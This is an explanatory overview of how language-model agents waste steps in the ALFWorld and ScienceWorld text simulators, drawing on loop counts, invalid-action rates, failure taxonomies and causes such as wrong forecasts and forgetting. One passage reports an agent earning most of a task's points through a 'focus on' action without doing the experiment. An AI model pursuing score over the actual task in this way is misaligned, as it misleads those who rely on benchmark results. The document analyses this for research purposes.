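# Irrelevant actions by language-model agents in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and how step-level reward prediction is tested against them

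## What are ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and which actions in them are irrelevant?

ALFWorld and ScienceWorld are text-only simulators. In ALFWorld the player does household chores, such as putting a clean cloth in a bathtub. In ScienceWorld the player carries out experiments from an elementary-school science course, such as boiling water or finding out whether a fork conducts electricity. Researchers use both to test language models as agents, which choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. The model writes a short command, the simulator returns an observation of a sentence or two, and this repeats until the model finishes the task or runs out of steps. The record of commands and observations from one attempt is called a trajectory.

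Agents in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld often fail by using up their steps on commands that the simulator rejects, commands they have already tried, or objects unrelated to the task. One response is to have a model score progress after every action. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests such scores on paired good and bad trajectories. What counts as a wasted step depends on each simulator's rules, which differ considerably.

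### ALFWorld

Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, combined ALFRED, a collection of household tasks in a 3D environment, with TextWorld, an engine for text games. The result has 3,553 training tasks and 274 more for evaluation, set in kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. Every task belongs to one of six types:

- Pick & Place: find an object and put it somewhere ("put a plate on the coffee table").
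- Examine in Light: hold an object and switch on a lamp.
- Clean & Place: wash the object in a sink first.
- Heat & Place: heat it in the microwave first.
- Cool & Place: cool it in the fridge first.
- Pick Two & Place: do the same job with two objects of one type.

*Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives its agent ten command forms: `go to`, `take … from`, `put … on`, `open`, `close`, `toggle`, `heat … with`, `cool … with`, `clean … with` and `look`. Shridhar and colleagues also include `inventory`, which lists what the agent is carrying, and `examine`. The commands are coarse, so one `heat` command stands for several physical movements in the 3D version.

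The opening text of each attempt lists every receptacle in the room (anything that can hold an object, such as a drawer, shelf, sofa or safe), but not the objects. The agent has to go to a desk to see what is on it, and has to go to a closed drawer and open it to see what is inside. This is called partial observability, because the agent receives only part of the world's state at each step and has to remember or guess the rest.

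When a command fails or would change nothing, the simulator prints "Nothing happens." The agent therefore cannot tell from the reply whether it got an object's name wrong, stood in the wrong place, or tried to open a drawer that was already open. An action is invalid if its preconditions do not hold, and admissible if the simulator will carry it out. A no-op is any action that leaves the simulated world unchanged. An admissible action can also be a no-op, as `inventory` is, and still be worth a step.

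The agent receives a single reward of 1 when it completes the task. Shridhar and colleagues limited training attempts to 50 steps, and later experimenters have mostly kept that limit, though some allow only 30. An agent that heats the mug and carries it to the right cabinet, but runs out of steps while still holding it, gets the same zero as one that spent the whole attempt opening and closing the fridge.

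### ScienceWorld

*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduces a larger, more complex simulator with ten connected locations: kitchen, bathroom, living room, bedroom, hallway, workshop, foundry, greenhouse, art studio and the outdoors. Its 30 tasks fall into ten categories: changes of state, temperature measurement, electrical circuits, friction, classifying objects, mixing chemicals, growing plants, life spans, life stages and Mendelian genetics. Each task has between 10 and 1,400 variations, which change the substance, the starting room or the furniture, and sometimes disable an obvious tool such as the stove.

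The agent has 25 kinds of action, including `connect`, `pour`, `dunk`, `mix`, `read` and `wait`. Combined with about 200 types of object, they make roughly 200,000 possible commands at each step, but very few are meaningful. The simulator can supply a list of valid commands.

ScienceWorld also changes when the agent does nothing. Heat flows between objects in contact, seeds grow, and plants without water die. An object that gets too hot catches fire and turns to ash unless someone puts the fire out. `wait` can therefore be a useful action, and it may be the best one available when a pot is on a hot stove. The label "no-op" fits ScienceWorld less well than ALFWorld, because a step in which the agent touches nothing can still bring the water closer to boiling.

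Scoring is also more generous, because each task has a few required goals and 2 to 15 optional subgoals, and completing any of them raises the score. Wang and colleagues score tasks from 0 to 1, while many later papers use 0 to 100. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example in which the agent must find a non-living thing and put it in a purple box in the bathroom. Opening the bathroom door earns 0.08, walking in earns 0.17, focusing on a glass cup earns 0.50, and moving the cup to the box earns the last 0.25.

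The `focus on` command is specific to ScienceWorld. It has no physical effect, but the agent uses it to declare which object it intends to work on. This prevents the agent from passing a melting task by accidentally leaving ice out. According to the prompt in Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), *Reward Is Enough*, focusing on a wrong object, or focusing more often than the task description specifies, ends the attempt as a failure. The simulator scores such failures as -100.

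A correct `focus on` action can earn more points than the experiment itself, so an agent can score high in ScienceWorld without completing the task. In a log from Song and colleagues, an agent that has to change the state of some water focuses on the water in a toilet and earns 66 of 100 points. It never boils or freezes anything, and it runs out of steps with a final score of 71.

A step can be useful even if it earns no reward. In a water-boiling run from Zhen and colleagues, the agent opens a cupboard and takes out the metal pot that will later hold the water, but neither step earns a reward. The optional subgoals also follow one standard method per task, so an agent that melts its ice over a campfire misses the reward for turning on the stove.

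Step limits in ScienceWorld vary between studies. Wang and colleagues allowed 100 steps, not counting invalid commands. Zhen and colleagues allowed 50, which is ample for some tasks and tight for others. Their trained agent needed 4 steps to identify the longest-lived animal, but its successful boiling runs on unfamiliar variations took 45 on average, and six wasted steps would push a run of that length past the limit. In ALFWorld, the same method succeeded on 97.8% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms, and those successes took 14.7 steps on average, which left many more steps to spare.

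### Policies, rewards and ReAct

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed so far. It can be a trained neural network or a random choice. One of Wang and colleagues' baselines picked at random from the list of valid commands at every step. It scored 0.07 or less on 29 of the 30 tasks, so choosing valid actions is usually not enough to do well. The exception, at 0.63, was finding a non-living thing, where almost any object in the room will do.

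Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error: the agent acts, collects rewards, and a training procedure makes the choices that led to more reward likelier. The usual quantity to maximise is the expected value of

Σ γᵗ rₜ

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In ALFWorld the sum collapses to γᵀ for an attempt that succeeds at step T, and to zero for one that fails. With γ = 0.99, success at step 15 is worth 0.86 and success at step 50 is worth 0.61. That gives some pressure to hurry. It gives no hint about which of the extra 35 steps were the wasted ones.

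The agent also gets no reward until its first success, and Shridhar and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried reinforcement learning on ALFWorld. Their agent wrote commands one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and they estimated the chance of randomly generating a valid ten-token command at about 7 in 10⁴⁴. They abandoned reinforcement learning and trained the agent to imitate a rule-based expert.

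Many language-model agents are prompted without being trained in the simulator. In the most common prompting method, *ReAct* (2022), the model writes its reasoning in plain language before it acts. Formally, ReAct expands the action set A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A thought from L doesn't change the simulator, but it can change what the model does next.

Researchers disagree about whether the thoughts help. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WESE*, ran the same model on 134 ALFWorld tasks and got 57% success with thoughts and 43% without. The gap suggests that thoughts helped their model, but they may not help every model with every prompt. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) instead attributes ReAct's performance to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the task at hand.

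### Five kinds of action

In the ALFWorld task "put some cd on safe", a Pick & Place goal, the agent is in a bedroom with a desk, a lamp, several drawers, a garbage can and a safe. It has to find a CD, pick it up and put it in the safe.

| Kind of action | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | `put cd 1 in/on safe 1`, with no CD in hand | "Nothing happens." |
| Repeated | `go to desk 1` again, when nothing there has changed | The same list of objects as before |
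| Valid but unrelated | `use desklamp 1` | The lamp goes on and the CD is no closer |
| Useful search that finds nothing | `open drawer 2`, with the CD still missing | An empty drawer, and one place fewer to look |
| Harmful or irreversible | `put cd 1 in/on garbagecan 1`, with the CD in hand | The agent must spend more steps getting it back |

From here on, an irrelevant action is one that neither brings the task closer to completion nor reveals anything useful for it. Invalid, repeated and unrelated actions usually fit this definition. Checking the empty drawer does not, because the agent learns something from it. Throwing the CD in the garbage technically fits, but it is worse than irrelevant because doing nothing would have been better.

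Each kind has exceptions. A failed command can be informative if the simulator explains the failure. In Zhen and colleagues' boiling run, the agent tries to turn on the stove and reads that it appears broken. The command changes nothing in the kitchen, but it is one of the most useful steps in the trajectory because the agent then goes to the foundry to heat its water. ALFWorld's "Nothing happens." message rarely gives the agent such useful information. The consequences of a failed command also vary between experiments. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that writes an invalid ScienceWorld command gets a generic message and another try, up to a limit.

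Repeating an action can be necessary. In one of Shridhar and colleagues' sample walkthroughs, the agent has to put two remote controls in an armchair. It issues `go to armchair 1` twice, once for each remote, and could not complete the task without the second trip. A repeat is wasteful when nothing relevant has changed since the last time. To identify repeats, some studies look for a command the agent has already used, while others look for an observation it has already received.

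Whether an action is unrelated depends on the goal. In another walkthrough, the task is to examine an alarm clock by lamplight, and `use desklamp 1` completes it. Successful attempts can also include unneeded actions. In the clean cloth walkthrough, the agent opens a drawer, sees a candle, and unnecessarily closes the drawer before moving on.

Putting the CD in the garbage can does little harm, because the agent can take it back out. Some mistakes in ScienceWorld are irreversible, such as using `focus on` on the wrong object, letting a plant die for lack of water, or burning an object to ash. A single step like these can fail the task, as fifty idle steps would in ALFWorld.

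### The empty drawer

Searches that find nothing are the hardest actions to judge, and both simulators require them. According to *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, agents in both simulators are uncertain about where objects are, and the possible locations vary much more in ALFWorld than in ScienceWorld. The paper's agent keeps a probability for each place an object might be. When it looks in a place and doesn't find the object, it removes that place and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.

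Suppose the CD is equally likely to be in any of five drawers, so each has a probability of 0.2. The agent opens one and finds it empty, which raises the probability for each of the other four to 0.25. The simulator gives no reward for this step, but the agent now has a better idea of where the CD is. Now suppose the agent opens the same drawer when it is already holding the CD. The command and reply are the same, but the step is wasted because the agent has already found the CD and knows about the safe from the opening text. If the task required two CDs, opening the drawer would be sensible again.

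Whether an action is relevant depends on the goal and on what the agent knows when it acts, so a list of bad commands can't identify irrelevant actions.

A search can take many steps even when the agent makes no mistakes. The room in the remote-control walkthrough has 21 drawers. If an object were equally likely to be in any of them, an agent that never checked the same drawer twice would open 11 on average to find it. Each drawer takes two commands, one to go there and one to open it, so the search would use about 22 of the 50 steps. Ten of the 11 drawers would not contain the object, but opening them would not be a mistake.

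Whether a step counts as wasted also depends on how much the labeler can see. Huang and colleagues describe an agent that has to clean some apples with soap. It starts in the hall, where the apples are in a drawer, but apples are usually in kitchens, so it goes to the kitchen and searches every corner. They call that effort wasted, which is true given a view of the whole house. But given what the agent had seen, the kitchen was a good first guess, and the search became wasteful only when the agent started rechecking places. A labeler who can see the simulator's full state will label the whole kitchen search as wasted, while one who reads only the trajectory up to each step will label just the end of it that way.

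## How do language-model agents waste steps, and how often?

Agents tend to waste several steps in a row. An agent that examines the same desk twice may well examine it five times, and an agent whose command fails may spend the rest of the attempt rewording it. Logs from September 2026 contain both habits, along with cases where agents return to places they have already searched, pick up the wrong object, or omit a step that the task requires.

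### Loops in ALFWorld

Qiu, Mower and colleagues (2026), in *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?*, studied agents built on diffusion language models. These models start from blanked-out text and fill in many words at once, whereas most language models write one word at a time. The two models they tested, each with 8 billion parameters, completed only 5% to 9% of ALFWorld tasks within 30 steps when using ordinary action selection.

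In one log the task is to look at a pencil under a desk lamp:

1. `go to desk 1` shows a lamp, a laptop and some other things, but no pencil.
2. `examine desk 1` returns the same list.
3. `go to desk 2` shows an alarm clock, a bowl and the pencil.
4. `examine desk 2`, five times in a row, returns that list five more times.
5. `take pencil 1 from desk 2`, `go to desk 1` and `use desklamp 1` finish the job.

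The agent succeeded even though six of its eleven commands gave it no new information. The simulator carried out all six, so counting only rejected commands will miss this loop, as will looking only at failed attempts.

The other log is much worse. The task is to put a clean egg in the microwave, so the agent has to find an egg and wash it in a sink first. It opens the fridge and takes an egg within three commands. Then it puts the egg back and alternates between `close fridge 1` and `open fridge 1`, three times each. It takes the egg out and puts it back again. It walks to the microwave, removes an apple, carries it to the fridge, and picks up and returns the egg a third time. It then goes back to the microwave, takes out a potato and puts it back. After 24 of its 30 steps, the egg is still in the fridge and the agent has not gone to a sink.

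That one attempt includes two alternating actions, repeated visits to places the agent had already searched, two wrong objects and a missing step. These patterns are easier to separate in theory than in a log. The fridge door also complicates the idea of a no-op, because each `open` and each `close` changes the simulated world, but the two together leave it unchanged.

Qiu and colleagues count loops by treating every complete repeat after the first occurrence as one retry, whether the repeated unit is a single action or an alternating pair. The five looks at desk 2 count as four retries, and the six commands spent on the fridge door count as two. The later trips between fridge and microwave add none, because the agent does something slightly different on each trip. The rule is easy to apply and hard to dispute, but it undercounts repetition by agents that wander in large circles.

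A low retry count doesn't by itself show that an agent is acting usefully. In one ALFWorld comparison, Qiu and colleagues had one of the models rescore 20 candidate actions by the probability it assigned to each, then choose among them. This produced fewer retries than taking the first valid action, but success also fell, from 5.5% of tasks to 0.75%. The agent repeated itself less and took a wider variety of useless actions.

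### Rejected commands and the wrong paint

ScienceWorld has many more commands than ALFWorld and many more ways to get one wrong. *SGG-REFLACT* (Jung and Jung, 2026) includes the log of an agent that has to mix violet paint. The agent runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, and uses ReflAct, a variant of ReAct in which the model compares its current state with the task goal before every action.

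The agent teleports to the art studio, looks around, opens a cupboard and looks at a drawer. It then asks for a cup of yellow paint, which the simulator flags as ambiguous. The agent picks an option, and a wooden cup goes into its inventory. Yellow was the wrong choice because violet needs red and blue. The agent could have recovered from that, but its next nine commands are malformed attempts to pour or use something, and the simulator returns "No known action matches that input" each time. The attempt ends after 15 actions with no paint mixed.

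With a different agent design, the same model finished the task in eight commands, and the environment rejected none of them. The model picked up the red and blue cups, poured their contents into a bowl, mixed them and focused on the result.

Picking up the wrong cup wastes a step or two, but using `focus on` with the wrong object can make the whole attempt fail, as the previous section explained. That mistake barely affects a count of wasted steps, since an agent can declare the wrong animal to be the longest-lived after only four commands.

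Jung and Jung report that 22–32% of invalid actions by GPT-4o and Llama repeat a command that had already failed in the same attempt. The remaining 68–78% are commands that the simulator had not yet rejected in that attempt. Some of those will be reasonable first tries, while others will be like the nine pouring commands, where the agent keeps trying the same idea in different words. A filter that blocks exact repeats of failed commands would therefore remove less than a third of the rejections.

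### Steps the agent never takes

Some attempts fail without any obvious misstep. In another ScienceWorld log from Jung and Jung, the task is to melt caesium. The agent writes a four-part plan: get the caesium, focus on it, "take actions to increase the temperature", and focus on the melted caesium. It finds the blast furnace, which would melt the caesium, but then teleports, looks and examines things until its steps run out, without ever putting the caesium in the furnace. Jung and Jung blame the failure on the third part of the plan, which restates the goal without naming an operation.

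Their log of an attempt to boil mercury ends similarly. The agent switches the furnace on but leaves it closed. It writes the same reflection about the closed furnace in each of its last five turns and finishes with a score of 0.05 out of 1. On tasks that involve freezing or melting, Llama using Jung and Jung's own agent design earned partial credit in 14 of 18 attempts and completed none of them.

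In ALFWorld, Llama with ReflAct completed 16 of 24 tasks that only required moving an object, but only 10 of 75 that also required cleaning, heating or cooling it. With plain ReAct, the same model completed 8 of 24 and 23 of 75, about a third of each. ReflAct makes the model think about the final goal at every turn, which may lead a small model to deliver objects without first cleaning, heating or cooling them. The success rates can't confirm this, because attempts that need more steps are also more likely to hit the 30-step limit.

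### Sorting failures with a decision tree

Reading logs one by one is slow, and readers will disagree about where an attempt went wrong. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) instead used a script to analyse 30 randomly chosen failed ALFWorld attempts by a ReAct agent running on GPT-5-mini. ALFWorld's observations use fixed wording, so the script can extract facts by matching text: how many of the required objects the agent saw, how often it picked one up, whether it cleaned, heated or cooled one, and how many it put in the right place.

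The script then works down a list and stops at the first description that fits:

| Furthest point the attempt reached | Label | Group |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never saw the target object | Target never seen | Incomplete |
| The task needs two objects and the agent saw only one | Partial pick-two | Incomplete |
| It saw enough objects but never picked one up | Inventory blocked | Overlooked |
| It picked one up but skipped the cleaning, heating or cooling | Skipped processing | Overlooked |
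| It did any required processing but put too few objects in the right place | Put phase failed | Overlooked |
| It passed every check and still got no reward | Edge case | Other |

Of the 30 failures, 8 were incomplete, which Jiang and colleagues define as the agent lacking information it needed. Another 20 were overlooked, meaning the information was already in the trajectory but the agent acted as if it were not. The remaining 2 were edge cases.

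If the attempt with the egg had ended after those 24 commands, the script would have labelled it "skipped processing", because the agent saw an egg, picked it up and never cleaned it. That label is correct and useful, but it doesn't show that the agent spent six commands on a fridge door. The script records the last three actions of each attempt to detect loops, but none of its branches uses them.

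The "overlooked" label can also include attempts in which the agent overlooked nothing. If an agent searches sensibly but finds the CD only on its last step, in the last drawer, the script labels the attempt "overlooked" because the agent saw the CD and never picked it up. The "target never seen" label doesn't separate wasteful searches from sensible ones, since it covers both an agent that worked through 20 empty drawers in order and one that opened the same drawer 20 times.

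Jiang and colleagues also sorted 30 failures from AppWorld, a simulator of everyday phone and web apps. A language model labelled each failure with one of seven causes, including faulty reasoning, a misread task and running out of steps. It attributed 10 failures to overlooked information, compared with 20 in ALFWorld. Some of this difference probably comes from the labels, because the ALFWorld script has no category for bad reasoning or running out of steps, so it labels any attempt that stalls after the agent has seen the object as "overlooked".

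In an experiment by the same researchers, a second model call wrote a plain report before every action in ALFWorld, listing where the agent was, what it was carrying, which objects it had seen and which receptacles it had not visited. The agent then chose its action again with the report in view. GPT-5-mini went from 77 completed tasks to 85, out of 109, and two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, also gained exactly eight tasks each. The reports helped, but if two thirds of GPT-5-mini's 32 original failures came from forgetting information it already had, they should have fixed more than eight. Either the reports were poor, the agent ignored them too, or the label "overlooked" also covers many other errors.

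### How many commands does the simulator reject?

The decision tree describes whole attempts. The most detailed per-action rates cited here come from Jung and Jung, who ran six agent designs on three models over 211 ScienceWorld attempts each. They counted an action as invalid if the simulator did not interpret or apply it.

In the simplest design, NoThinking, the model writes each command without reasoning. In Plan-and-Act, the model writes a plan in its first turn and then follows it. In SGG-ReflAct, the paper's own method, a separate planner writes four sub-goals at the start, and the agent names the sub-goal it is working on before every action. BeamSGG-ReflAct is the same except that the planner searches through several candidate plans. An attempt counted as solved if it scored at least 0.7 out of 1.

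| Model | Agent design | Invalid actions | Invalid in last third of attempt | Actions per attempt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | NoThinking | 20.9% | 25.0% | 24.7 | 53.6% |
| | ReAct | 35.3% | 41.7% | 22.6 | 59.2% |
| | Plan-and-Act | 23.3% | 24.8% | 28.3 | 54.0% |
| | ReflAct | 34.2% | 42.9% | 20.2 | 55.5% |
| | BeamSGG-ReflAct | 24.9% | 29.3% | 21.6 | 63.5% |
| | SGG-ReflAct | 27.7% | 36.3% | 20.8 | 64.0% |
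| GPT-4o-mini | NoThinking | 26.6% | 29.5% | 25.6 | 20.9% |
| | ReAct | 31.9% | 35.0% | 23.2 | 40.8% |
| | Plan-and-Act | 24.4% | 25.4% | 25.3 | 36.0% |
| | ReflAct | 32.7% | 39.0% | 23.1 | 40.3% |
| | BeamSGG-ReflAct | 30.0% | 39.0% | 20.4 | 43.6% |
| | SGG-ReflAct | 32.6% | 45.5% | 20.3 | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NoThinking | 45.5% | 72.2% | 22.8 | 13.3% |
| | ReAct | 44.9% | 68.7% | 21.5 | 18.5% |
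| | Plan-and-Act | 39.5% | 62.4% | 23.4 | 11.8% |
| | ReflAct | 43.3% | 71.4% | 19.9 | 25.6% |
| | BeamSGG-ReflAct | 34.2% | 56.9% | 17.5 | 26.5% |
| | SGG-ReflAct | 29.9% | 49.7% | 19.1 | 33.6% |

Multiplying the rejection rate by the number of actions gives between five and ten rejected commands per attempt for every combination in the table. GPT-4o without reasoning is at the low end and Llama without reasoning is at the high end. Some of these tasks allow only 10 or 15 steps, so rejected commands can use up a large share of the limit.

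Llama is the only model on which fewer rejections coincide with more solved tasks, and only for Jung and Jung's two designs. On GPT-4o, NoThinking has the lowest rejection rate but solves the fewest tasks. GPT-4o-mini solves more tasks with SGG-ReflAct than with ReflAct, but its rejection rate stays the same. An agent can keep its rejection rate low by walking around and looking at things, since the simulator almost always accepts those commands. The caesium attempt, in which the agent teleported and examined things, would therefore score quite well on this measure.

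Jung and Jung also warn against reading too much into the number of actions. BeamSGG-ReflAct on Llama takes the fewest actions in the table, 17.5 per attempt, but its success rate is 7 percentage points lower than that of SGG-ReflAct, which takes 19.1. One reason may be that an attempt in their experiments ends when the agent writes ten commands in a row that the simulator can't parse, as well as when it solves the task or reaches the step limit. An agent that gets stuck early therefore has a short attempt. The cutoff also lowers the rejection rates, because without it a stuck agent could have kept writing unparseable commands up to the step limit.

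Comparing only tasks that both agents solve gives a fairer measure of efficiency. On the 105 ScienceWorld tasks that GPT-4o solved with both designs, it averaged 13.6 steps with ReflAct and 14.0 with SGG-ReflAct. On 115 ALFWorld tasks, the averages were 11.2 and 11.5. GPT-4o-mini's ScienceWorld average fell from 17.1 steps with ReflAct to 14.4 with SGG-ReflAct, but most of the differences are within about a step. SGG-ReflAct solved more tasks but took about as many steps on each. If this holds generally, the waste that matters is mostly in failed attempts, and shortening successful ones won't help much.

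### Rejections pile up late

The simulator rejects a larger share of the agent's actions as an attempt goes on. For Llama with ReflAct, the rejection rate is 14.5% in the first third of an attempt, 44.1% in the second and 71.4% in the last. For SGG-ReflAct, it rises from 8.7% in the first third to 49.7% in the last.

In *Multi²*, Park and Kwon (2026) use the term objective drift for agents' gradual movement away from their goal over a long attempt. They attribute it to small execution mistakes that add up until the agent's situation no longer matches its intentions. They found that Llama-3.1-8B with ReAct does worse on ScienceWorld tasks as the tasks get longer. The rising rejection rates fit their explanation. An early mistake leaves the agent with a false belief, for instance that it is holding something, and later commands that depend on that belief fail.

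The simulator rejected a larger share of ReflAct's actions late in an attempt than early, whether the attempt succeeded or failed. Jung and Jung separated the two groups to check whether part of the overall rise came from failed attempts, which might be long and supply most of the late rejections. In successful attempts, the simulator rejected 2.6% of actions early and 37.0% late. The rates were much higher in failed attempts, at 16.3% early and 76.8% late.

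Jung and Jung also argue that bad formatting can't explain the rise in the invalid-action rate, since a model's ability to format commands doesn't decline halfway through an attempt. But the commands also change. Attempts tend to open with `teleport`, `look around` and `pick up`, which are easy to phrase, while pouring, mixing and connecting come later. In the violet paint attempt, every malformed command was a `pour` or a `use`. Comparing the same type of command early and late would separate drift in the model from the difficulty of the commands. Jung and Jung acknowledge that the invalid-action rate is only a proxy, and they leave separating phrasing errors from mistaken beliefs to later work.

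Agent design makes some difference to how wasted steps accumulate, but a plan alone does little to keep an agent on task. When Jung and Jung gave ReflAct on Llama a plan without changing its instructions, its success rate rose by 1.9 percentage points. Telling the agent to identify which part of the plan it was on, and to reflect on that part, raised the rate by another 6.1 points.

### Do stronger models still do this?

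All three models in the table date from 2024, and the diffusion models that looped in ALFWorld are small, so their rates are a poor guide to how often a frontier model would waste steps at the end of 2026.

An agent trained in ALFWorld, like Zhen and colleagues', can complete nearly all of its tasks, but newer models still get stuck on some when researchers only give them a generic prompt. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, plain ReAct completed 70.6% of tasks with GPT-5-mini, 80.7% with Qwen3.5-27B and 33.0% with Qwen3.5-9B. In Jung and Jung's tests, GPT-4o completed 80.6% with ReAct and 90.3% with SGG-ReflAct. The two groups used different numbers of tasks, 109 and 134, so differences of a few points between their results aren't meaningful.

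The best evidence on how a strong model wastes steps comes from simulators other than ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. *ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces four environments whose rules the agent has to discover. In one, each light switches only if certain other lights are on or off. In another, the agent has to get a software project running by installing compatible package versions. The other two involve trading stocks and managing a power grid. Agents get 120 or 200 steps. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest overall of more than 15 models tested, solved 44% of the light puzzles on average, compared with 82% for humans.

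Xu and colleagues read through 47 of Gemini's failed attempts and marked every problem they found, so one attempt can count several times:

- limited exploration in 38, where the agent settled on a theory too early and stopped testing alternatives;
- memory problems in 27, where it had found the relevant fact and later failed to use it;
- stagnation in 13, where it repeated invalid actions in spite of clear negative feedback;
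- poor planning in 2.

In a bit over a quarter of its failed attempts, a strong model still repeats actions that the simulator has just rejected. This share isn't comparable to Jung and Jung's 22–32%, which is a share of individual invalid actions, not of attempts.

The light puzzles resemble ALFWorld in that an agent whose switch doesn't work gets only a generic failure message, much like "Nothing happens." The puzzle is also deterministic, so pressing the same switch again with the lights in the same state can never work. Xu and colleagues measure this repetition with a loop ratio, the share of actions that immediately repeat the previous action in the same state without progress. Models with higher loop ratios solved fewer puzzles. The loop ratio is stricter than Qiu and colleagues' retry count, and it would not count an agent repeatedly opening and closing a fridge, because each action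 changes the state.

These environments hide their rules by design, which probably makes Gemini look more prone to loops than it would be in household tasks. When Xu and colleagues told it the rules, it solved all of the light puzzles, and its success on the software task rose from 66% to 97%. In ALFWorld, the prompt normally lists the available commands, and washing a dirty egg in the sink is common knowledge. A strong model should have less to discover there and get stuck less often. But it still has to find the egg, and limited exploration was by far Gemini's most common problem.

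## Why do agents keep taking actions that change nothing?

Researchers have proposed four explanations. The agent may be wrong about which commands will work, it may not know how an object behaves, it may fail to use a reply it has already received, or its training may never have penalized useless steps. All four can occur in one attempt, and it is rarely clear from a log which one caused a given mistake. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that change one thing and count the wasted steps again.

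### Expecting a pickup that doesn't happen

An agent can avoid a useless command only if it foresees that the command will do nothing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, tested this foresight by giving a model the task, the current observation and a proposed action, and asking it to write the next observation. In one ALFWorld case, the model predicted that `take soapbottle 2 from garbagecan 1` would pick up the bottle, but the simulator printed "Nothing happens." In a ScienceWorld case, the model predicted that `connect green light bulb anode to switch cathode using yellow wire` would make the connection, but the simulator didn't recognise the command.

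These two cases are illustrations, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen. The model's prompt also included records of similar actions, and Zhang and colleagues think these misled it into predicting success because related commands had succeeded. Without any records, three open models with 9 to 31 billion parameters reproduced the next observation exactly in under 4% of ALFWorld cases and under 8% of ScienceWorld cases. Exact matching is a harsh test because a model can be right about the pickup but word it differently, and it can only guess what is in an unopened drawer.

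If wrong forecasts cause rejected commands, better forecasts should prevent some rejections. The researchers' system retrieves past transitions and collects rules from its errors. For one model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, it raised exact matches from 3.6% to 52.9% in ALFWorld and from 0.4% to 51.6% in ScienceWorld. A ReAct agent running on the same model then used these forecasts to choose its actions. ALFWorld accepted 79.8% of its commands, up from 72.1%, but the accepted share in ScienceWorld stayed at about 35%. Bad forecasts therefore seem to explain some of the rejections in ALFWorld. The ScienceWorld result is harder to interpret because agents often ignore forecasts. In a version that showed only confident forecasts, the agents changed their planned action on 5% to 17% of the steps where they saw one.

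Even a small model can probably learn ALFWorld's rules well enough to predict when a command will fail, but not where an unseen object such as the CD is. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 48,000 ALFWorld transitions. It predicted the next observation exactly 99.7% of the time when that observation followed from what the agent had already seen, and 26% of the time when the observation revealed new objects.

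### One reply for every mistake

ALFWorld makes it hard for an agent to learn how objects work during an attempt. In a trace from *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent has to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It picks up a hand towel, carries it to a sink and tries to clean it, but the environment replies "Nothing happens." It gets the same reply when it tries to take the soap from the sink, because it can hold only one object and still has the towel. Every later `take` fails for the same reason, and the agent is still holding the towel when it reaches a countertop with a cloth on it. Putting the towel down would have solved the problem, but nothing in the replies indicated that.

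ScienceWorld sometimes explains why a command failed, but not when it can't parse the command. For example, an agent that enters `connect battery cathode to green light bulb` is told that it has to name a specific contact point on the bulb, and the command works once the agent adds the word "cathode" to specify one.

Although missing knowledge is a good explanation for an agent's first failure, it is a poor explanation for a fifth identical command, because the agent has already seen that command fail four times.

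### Replies the agent has already seen

Agents repeat some actions because they no longer have a record of them. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 partial histories from CodeGym, a benchmark in which agents solve tasks by calling software tools. Each history stopped just before the model, Qwen3-8B, chose its next action. The model repeated its latest call in 3.3% of samples when the history included that call and its result, and in 48.8% when the researchers deleted them.

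Many agents have an incomplete record of their earlier steps, because prompt length is limited and the software around the model summarises or drops older steps to fit. Gao and colleagues, for example, gave their agent only the five most recent observations and actions, so the prompt would no longer show that it had checked a drawer ten steps earlier. *ARLArena* (2026) describes failed ALFWorld attempts in which agents walked around for long stretches and rarely interacted with objects, and suggests that they may have lost track of what they had tried.

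Forgetting explains only part of this behavior. With its full history available, Qwen3-8B still repeated a call and got the same result in 29.0% of CodeGym tasks. With summaries, the figure was 57.3%, and in 25.2% of those runs the model repeated a call that still appeared word for word in its prompt. Chen and colleagues also tried a filter that blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result. The model still proposed calls it had already made in 71.3% of tasks with the filter, compared with 69.8% without it.

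One reason may be that a failed action leaves the model's input nearly unchanged, which makes the same output likely. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) tested a language model on a mechanical puzzle in which some joints can't move until others have. Without added errors, the model repeated a sequence of at least three actions in about 80% of trials. When the researchers added random errors to the states, this figure fell by about 26% at an error rate near 40%, then rose again at higher rates. The initial drop fits the idea that an unchanging observation helps to sustain the repetition.

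Agents can also overlook evidence that is more specific than a repeated reply. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of the runs, evidence contradicted the agents' error before the run failed, but in 60 of those 68 no agent acted on it. In 41 of those 60, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. The agents or their tools responded to a problem in 34 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agent made a new plan based on the same mistaken belief, and the loop returned in another form.

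These runs involved question answering and programming, not household chores, and a language model annotated them. The sample also has no successful runs. Agents that succeed may overlook contradictions nearly as often, so the 68 runs don't show how much the overlooked evidence contributed to failure.

### Rewarding the whole attempt

Reinforcement learning could train these habits away, but the usual reward depends only on whether the attempt succeeded. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLVMR* that training only on final success often reinforces flawed or inefficient ways of reaching it.

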